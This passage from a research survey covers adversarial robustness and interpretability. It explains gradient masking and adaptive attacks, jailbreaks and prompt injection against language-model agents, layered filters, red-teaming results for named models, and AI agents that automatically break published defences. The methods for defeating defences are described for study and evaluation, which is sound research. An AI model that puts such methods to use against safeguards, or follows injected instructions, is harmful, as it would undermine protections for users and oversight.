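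Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained at different strengths on ImageNet. They could not measure superposition, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations and used the error in reconstructing them as a substitute. The error was lower for more robust networks, as they expected if robust networks store fewer overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but a plausible one is that the activations of more robust networks may vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. In Elimadi's GPT-2 models, more robust training did concentrate the variation in fewer directions.

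Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features an image activated in the last stage of ResNet-18. The average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images attacked with PGD, an increase that an attack on many overlapping features would produce. With a weaker one-step attack, the average was only 128. Neither this measurement nor the previous one shows that reducing superposition in a real network would make it more robust, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce it directly.

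Stevinson and colleagues controlled how much classes overlapped in one layer by inserting a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly it pushed towards classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with what the overlaps predicted. The correlation was 0.89 with two neurons for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and 0.16 with ten neurons. Image classifiers usually have hundreds of neurons at this point, so overlap between classes in the last layer probably explains little of the fragility of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Overlap may still matter in earlier layers, and a strong penalty on large weights produced similar correlations without a narrow layer. The correlations also describe which classes successful attacks push towards, not how easily attacks succeed.

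The strongest evidence against the simple hypothesis comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They estimated the effective number of features in a layer from each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has a 70% share and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6, since the layer mostly uses one feature. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

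Adversarial training reduced $F$ in narrow networks and on harder tasks, but increased it in wide networks and on easy tasks. If superposition were the general cause of vulnerability, $F$ should have fallen in every case. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the deep layers disappeared in a version a quarter as wide.

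The two studies of ResNet-18 may be compatible. ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR-10, so the pattern Bereska and colleagues report would imply fewer features on ImageNet after adversarial training. But both studies depend on sparse autoencoders, which can copy activations well without finding most of the underlying patterns. The premise of superposition is also uncertain for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a neuron responding to several unrelated things does not prove superposition, and that methods such as autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition.

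### Superposition and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to faint patterns in the data that predict the label. The two accounts fit together if those patterns are among the features a network stores in superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to show this in the same kind of toy network, using 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features in every setting. Ordinary networks kept all 100 features in two of the four settings.

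The design made this result very likely. Strong features were 30 times as large as weak ones, and the attacker's budget was one tenth of the average length of the input. That budget was at least about five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attack could overwhelm any of them. Elimadi also chose settings in which adversarial training was already known to remove more features. The experiment shows that the two accounts can be combined, but it is not evidence that real networks work this way.

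Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature's fragility as a property of the pattern in the data, given what the attacker may change. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that fragility depends on the network, so the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately from the features that decide the answer, and fragile in one that doesn't. The relabelling experiment doesn't settle which view is right, because Gorton and Lewis can reply that attacks contain mixtures of useful features, from which a new network can learn. Nakkiran's attacks, which fooled one network and almost no others, could exploit an arrangement of features that only that network has.

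To distinguish between the accounts, researchers could train two networks on the same images and force only one to represent its features separately. If superposition causes fragility, that network should be harder to fool. If fragility comes from the data alone, both should be about equally vulnerable, as long as they use the same features.

### Repairs guided by explanations

Interpretability has helped more with misleading cues than with deliberate attacks. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of a small language model. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy was only about 62%, because it had mostly learned to detect gender. A person then inspected the autoencoder features behind its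 answers and switched off the ones related to gender. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and to 93% after the classifier was retrained without those features.

Ordinary training on balanced biographies also gave about 93%. That simpler method needs biographies of male nurses and female professors, which the exercise assumed were unavailable. A fairer baseline would delete names, pronouns and other gendered words before training, which needs neither balanced data nor access to the model's activations.

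In 2023, Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues repaired CLIP in a similar way, by switching off attention heads that mostly represented location. Attention heads are the units that move information between parts of an image. The change raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from about 48% to about 73%. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% without looking inside the network, by sampling the four groups equally often during training. The two results aren't directly comparable, because their network had trained on Waterbirds images with group labels, while CLIP hadn't trained on the dataset.

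In both repairs, people already knew which cue to look for. Looking inside a model is more valuable when nobody suspects the problem. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which suggested that writing could override what a picture showed. CLIP classified a photographed apple as a Granny Smith with about 86% confidence, but as an iPod with more than 99% confidence when a paper label reading "iPod" was stuck to it. The neurons gave researchers a reason to try this test, though anyone could have found the failure without them.

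None of these repairs protects a network against an attacker who follows its gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried to provide this protection by training classifiers to have gradients that look meaningful to people. The classifiers became significantly more robust, and the same objective improved existing forms of adversarial training. This is the best evidence that a property associated with interpretability can produce robustness. But the training rewarded how the gradients looked and did not require anyone to understand how the network worked.

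### Explanations under attack

Explanations can be as fragile as the predictions they are meant to explain. In 2017 Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou made barely visible changes to images that moved the area highlighted by the saliency map but left the predicted label the same. In 2019 Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues made such maps resemble almost any pattern they chose.

The cause is the curvature of the network's output. For a small change $\delta$,

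$$\nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the slopes change. A change at right angles to the gradient hardly affects the output. If $H$ is large in that direction, though, the gradient itself can turn sharply, and so does any map drawn from it. Such a map may correctly describe the network's response at that exact image and still be useless to a doctor, because an almost identical scan would give a different one. Smoother networks have more stable maps, so robustness research can help directly here.

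Tools that read a model's internal activity can also fail under attack, as Aaron Li and colleagues reported for sparse autoencoders in 2026. The matched photographs in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* raise another problem for image networks. If a slightly altered photo of a dog produces almost the same internal values as a photo of a ship, a tool that reads those values will indicate a ship. This accurately reflects the network's own error, but it doesn't reveal that the photo was altered.

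### Where the two aims meet and where they separate

A network can be both more robust and easier to interpret but have lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues analysed an artificial task with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many very weak ones. Together the weak features identify the label more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all with small changes. They proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both, and a person can easily understand it. Pursuing robustness and interpretability together would mean accepting such losses in clean accuracy, and the GPT-2 model's decline on the year task suggests that language models may have similar losses.

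Robustness and interpretability are separate aims for networks that already exist. Adversarial training replaces an ordinary network with a different one, so explaining the robust network does not explain the original. An explanation of the original has to include its use of faint patterns.

Robustness and interpretability also address different kinds of error. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 cannot remove the sea from a photograph, so a network can be robust to such changes and still recognise ships by the water around them. Interpretability methods, or tests on new backgrounds, can help find and remove that cue, but removing it leaves the network as exposed to small attacks as before.

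Robustness and interpretability may conflict directly in large networks. If Bereska and colleagues' result for wide networks holds more generally, a network with spare capacity can become more robust by adding features. Researchers would then have more features to identify and explain in the robust network than in the ordinary one.

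## Why has progress been slow, and do language models repeat the pattern?

For years, researchers published defences that looked robust only because the attacks used to test them were too weak. Better tests exposed many of these failures, but real progress stayed slow because the usual benchmarks pose a narrow problem that has turned out to be hard, and because checking other people's defences takes a lot of work and earns little credit. Early defences for language models repeated the pattern. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, defeated most of those that researchers re-examined. The best models have since become much harder to hijack in a few attempts, although persistent attackers still succeed.

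### Defences that hide the gradient

Gradient masking is a common way for a defence to look robust when it isn't. The defence makes the network's gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the network just as vulnerable. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, and the researcher takes the failure as evidence of robustness.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to the network. A tiny change to a value of 118 has no effect, because 118 and 118.1 both round to 112. The slope of the rounding function is therefore zero at almost every brightness value. The fast gradient sign method uses this slope to choose its changes, so it returns the original picture. Robust accuracy then equals clean accuracy, which makes the defence look perfect.

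An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the slopes. If the loss rises with this value, the attacker adds the full budget of 8, raising it from 118 to 126. The rounded value that reaches the network then jumps from 112 to 128, a change of 16, which is twice the budget. Other values don't change after rounding, since 105 and 113 both round to 112. On average the network still receives a change of 8, so the rounding gives little or no protection.

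Extreme confidence can hide a gradient too. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100 doesn't change its answers, but it turns a gap of 2 between the top two scores into a gap of 200. The slope of the usual loss depends on the probability of the wrong classes, which is now about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning rounds that to zero.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks designed around the masking defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. A defence therefore needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence, because a standard attack may fail on a detail such as rounding even when damaging changes to the input exist.

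Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences whose creators had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. The team chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result is not a failure rate for the field, but it does show that trying adaptive attacks was not enough to ensure an adequate test. The team concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defence.

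Talluri recounts a broader test from 2020, when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack. They re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Masking can also arise unintentionally. Talluri describes a 2025 study in which TRADES, the training method behind several record networks, masked gradients at certain settings of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$.

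Simple checks catch some of these errors. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recall two in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. An attack should do better with more computation, and it should always succeed with no budget limit, so an unlimited attack that fails must be flawed.

### A narrow problem that stayed hard

Weak tests explain false progress, but they don't explain why networks that passed good tests improved so slowly. Adversarial training still worked when researchers re-tested defenses in 2018, yet robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has reached only about 75%, and some of the attacked images that networks still misclassify no longer match their labels. Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks, but they cover only small changes to the input, and certified networks are much less accurate.

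Progress has been slow partly because of how researchers posed the problem. Small perturbation budgets made defences easy to compare, but Schwinn and colleagues note that defences that score well in these tests can fail when colours or the weather change, or when someone adds an object to the scene.

Talluri cites a 2023 comparison, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Even for models whose average robustness had improved, accuracy against the most damaging attack was worse than random guessing. A worst-case score depends mostly on the most severe attacks, so this result is not comparable with robust accuracy at a single modest attack strength. But it does show that average robustness across attacks is a poor guide to robustness against the worst one.

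Schwinn and colleagues blame much of the slow progress on researchers who tried to improve benchmark numbers without testing rigorously. Interpretability researchers had a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, because reconstruction scores rose but did not measure how well anyone understood the network.

### Checking is expensive and earns little credit

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence of how much work it takes to check published defences. To build the benchmark, the team selected 211 varied papers that described image defences and linked to public code, but got the defences from only 46 of them running. Most of the others still did not work after a few hours of effort, usually because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether the other papers' claims are correct.

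Carlini and colleagues also describe a problem with incentives. Researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break between eight and thirteen at once and identify a new kind of failure. A flawed defence may therefore go unchallenged until someone has found enough others like it.

Commercial interests may add to the problem. Schwinn and colleagues point out that companies must balance their models' robustness against usefulness, and that safety start-ups may profit from the defences they evaluate. University researchers are freer to publish unfavourable results but have less computing power. Even the smallest language models in robustness benchmarks have more than 7 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as the largest network in the CIFAR-10 scaling study.

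The evidence that incentives slowed progress is weaker than the evidence that cost did. The number of defences that would not run was measured, whereas the claims about credit and commercial interest are experienced researchers' observations.

### What changes with language models

Research on language models deals mainly with two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer wants it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in an email, web page or other material the model reads, that makes the model act against its user's wishes. Prompt injection matters most for agents, models that can use tools to do things such as send messages or edit files.

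*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that security problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than those for image classifiers. It warns that another decade of work could produce little meaningful progress.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | Wrong label | Often "harmful" text, with no formal definition |
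| What the attacker may change | Each pixel value, by at most 8/255 | Any of the text, and in some studies the model's weights |
| Searching for attacks | Follow the gradient | Gradients are a poor guide, because text changes one whole token at a time |
| Counting successes | Compare labels | A person or another model judges the output |
| What researchers test | A fixed, public network | Often a private system that its developer keeps updating |

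Jailbreaks have no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget for images, since some outputs should never appear whatever the input. But not every harmful output shows a weakness, because a model that repeats a harmful sentence on request gives the user no new information.

Unlearning, or removing something a model has learned, shows how a well-defined problem can become vague. It originally meant removing the influence of one training example, so that the model would match a model never trained on that example. Researchers now try to remove whole subjects, such as bioweapons or the Harry Potter books. Knowledge of the books comes from reviews and fan discussions as well as the text, and knowledge of bioweapons overlaps with ordinary biology, so it is unclear exactly what to remove. Training a comparison model without the subject is also very expensive.

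The lack of a definition makes solutions harder to find. Without a precise set of attacks, researchers can't certify that a model is robust, and developers mostly train their models against attacks they already know. Rando and colleagues reported that people could still find better attacks on language models than automated methods could, whereas automated methods do better on images. Some researchers want models that resist harmful retraining as well as harmful inputs. To test such a model, they must search over changes to its weights, which often have 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input.

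Evaluation is difficult because researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Schwinn and colleagues add that judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing. If a defence uses the same judge to filter its answers, it blocks every answer that would count against it, so it gets a perfect score even if harmful answers that the judge misses still reach the user. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so researchers have to measure usefulness too.

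Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking because an ordinary program can check whether an agent took an unauthorised action, such as sending an email. The worst case is still hard to search for because the attacker can write almost anything.

### Objections, and the case for smaller problems

Rando and colleagues discuss four views that conflict with their own. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could also define toy problems for language models, for example by letting the attacker add only a fixed number of words, but they have mostly chosen not to. Much of the original argument holds despite this objection, because progress on a realistic problem is still hard to measure.

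Others argue that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than stopping adversarial images, because a language model need only avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier must give the label "cat" to cats and withhold it from everything else. Rando and colleagues reply that the same forbidden knowledge can take many forms, including answers that are harmless on their own but harmful together. Some defences check a model's internal activations for signs of harmful output. Later attacks defeated similar detectors for adversarial images, and have also defeated some of the newer ones for language models.

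Companies increasingly surround a model with filters and monitoring to make failures rare, and some people think this is sufficient. Rando and colleagues accept that it protects users but object that it makes systems harder for outsiders to test. Others say that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true of typical attacks, but as of early 2025 they saw little improvement in the worst case.

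They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to improve scientific understanding. Showing that a deployed model can cause harm is valuable even without a precise definition of harm. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress, because researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of solving the broader ones.

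Schwinn and colleagues make a similar but more detailed proposal. For example, developers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers would know in advance that a successful attack exists, and could check for the key without a judge. They could also test for one easily recognised kind of output, such as slurs, instead of combining copyright violations, toxicity and other harms into one score. Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards, more work on open models, and access to commercial models that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period.

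The hidden-key test would be good for comparing attacks, because a failure to find the key shows that the search was too weak. It is less informative about defences, because a defence that protects one key may not protect anything else. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this gap between simple tests and reality, noting that people, not automated searches, discovered that simple rewording could defeat many models' safeguards. Simple tests may also become obsolete quickly as models improve.

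### Twelve more broken defences

In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that outsiders would be unlikely to re-test language-model defences as they had image defences, because of the cost. Eight months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did so in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The prediction was wrong, but the concern about resources was reasonable, since the team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

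An earlier study had a similar result for prompt injection in material from outside sources. It bypassed all eight defences it evaluated, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). The original evaluations of those defences had made much the same mistake as the early work on images, by using fixed lists of attacks or weak automated searches that took no account of the defence.

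These studies estimate what a well-equipped attacker can achieve. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' work as having full knowledge of the defence, which a real attacker may lack.

*AutoDojo* also found that one defence, Progent, held up better. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, Progent and four other defences reduced a fixed attack's success almost to zero. An adaptive attack regained some success against the other four, but not against Progent. Progent uses ordinary program code to restrict the tools an agent may use, so an attacker who fools the model still cannot make it use a blocked tool. Such restrictions cannot stop every attack, because an agent that needs permission to send email can still be tricked into sending the wrong email.

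### How much harder are the models to attack?

The clearest evidence of improvement is on prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports results for models from several companies on the same benchmark.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
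| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

More capable models may be more robust. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and its failure rate was less than half Luna's. But the companies do not publish the models' sizes, and the three may also differ in training. Sol did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and was ten times as likely to fail as Opus 5. A difference that large between leading models suggests that training specifically against these attacks matters at least as much as general capability.

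Repeated attempts also helped attackers less than they would if each attempt were independent. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured figure was 20%, probably because successes were concentrated in certain scenarios.

Evidence is mixed on whether letting a model reason for longer before it answers makes it more robust. In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that more reasoning made the company's o1 models more robust to many attacks. Success rates often fell towards zero, with important exceptions. Later that year, Tong Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning could make open models less robust if attackers could see or influence the intermediate steps. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had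 the lowest attack success rate, 1.47% of chats, but the models differed in many other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

**Layered safeguards.** A second safeguard can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. If a model resists 90% of attacks and a separate filter also stops 90%, only 1% get past both. This assumes that the filter works as well on attacks that fool the model as it does on others, but an adaptive attacker will look for inputs that fool both.

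In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% by adding filters to a model's inputs and outputs. The filters increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public test of a similar system, four of 339 participants still got through all eight levels. VentureBeat reports that an Anthropic model stopped 96% of prompt injection attacks in tests of tool use, and 99.4% with additional safeguards. VentureBeat also cautions that companies use different attacks and measures, so their published figures are not directly comparable.

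**Training against attacks.** OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, which learn to resist as GPT-Red improves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which benefited from this training, failed one-sixth as often on direct prompt injections as the company's best model from four months earlier, with no loss of general performance. About 3.8% of a stronger set of attacks still succeeded.

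Training of this kind does not always help. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, compared models trained to resist prompt injection with undefended ones on 97 agent tasks and 1,000 attack prompts. The training made the models much worse at completing tasks, and simple attacks still bypassed the defences at high rates. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. The variety of attacks may therefore matter more than their number. GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks as its targets improve, which may be one reason for OpenAI's better results.

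### Persistent attackers still get through

Tests that allow only a few attempts can miss weaknesses that a patient attacker would find. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker could read the agent's earlier responses and change its approach, but the agent started afresh each time. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases in the first round, and in 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 rounds.

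Competitions with human attackers show an even larger gap between average and worst-case results. In the Gray Swan competition, participants broke every model many times for every kind of forbidden behaviour, including the model that failed in only 1.47% of chats. At that rate, 100,000 chats would produce about 1,470 failures. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack agents without the user noticing. No model withstood every attack.

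The models are therefore harder to attack on average, but none of these results shows that they are secure in the worst case. We also cannot compare a 2% failure rate on prompt injection with the 0% robust accuracy of undefended image classifiers, because the image tests use white-box attacks, whereas outsiders who test commercial language models usually see only the models' outputs. Schneier writes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

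### Can AI do the testing?

If AI agents could design adaptive attacks, researchers could check defences with less effort and would not need to publish each break to make the work worthwhile. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents do this for image defences. It contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual limit on the size of changes. An attack succeeds if it reduces the network's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

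Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages.

1. Get the defended network to run on a given image.
2. Make it possible to calculate gradients through the whole defence.
3. Try a one-step attack, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an attack with many small steps.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most failures therefore came from difficulties with code before the agent launched an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. The agent also never found the right remedy for gradient masking, in which the gradient exists but points in a useless direction, although human experts had learned to handle this problem years earlier.

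Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version of the paper that July.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored similarly on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones. Scores on simplified defences are therefore a poor guide to performance on research code.

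These scores are well over a year old, and the public results page, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main obstacle was working with large, unfamiliar codebases. Agents have since become much better at this, so current ones would probably break many more of the defences. A high score would need careful interpretation, though, because some of the defences have published breaks that a model may have seen in training. This hardly mattered in 2025, because giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results, but a more capable model might make better use of such a paper.

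The cost was already low in 2025, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence depending on the model, so attacking all 75 would cost at most about $280. A conference could afford to run such an agent on every defence submitted to it, which would catch some errors before publication.

Agents have also begun to design attacks on language models, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that they developed methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Testing deployed agents still costs more than testing image defences. SC Media's *Open-source tool makes red teaming AI agents up to 125x cheaper* (2026) cites an estimate by NVIDIA researchers that specially trained open models could cut the total cost of such testing from $100,000 to just over $1,000. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, three different attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone,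 but they also made three times as many attempts.

Tramèr concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Automated testing has made that look too pessimistic, but an AI agent's failure to find an attack doesn't prove that a system is secure, just as a person's failure wouldn't. Automation also works best where a program can recognise a successful attack, such as a wrong image label or an unauthorised email. Attacks that try to elicit harmful text still need a reliable way to judge whether the text is harmful, even if automation makes them faster.
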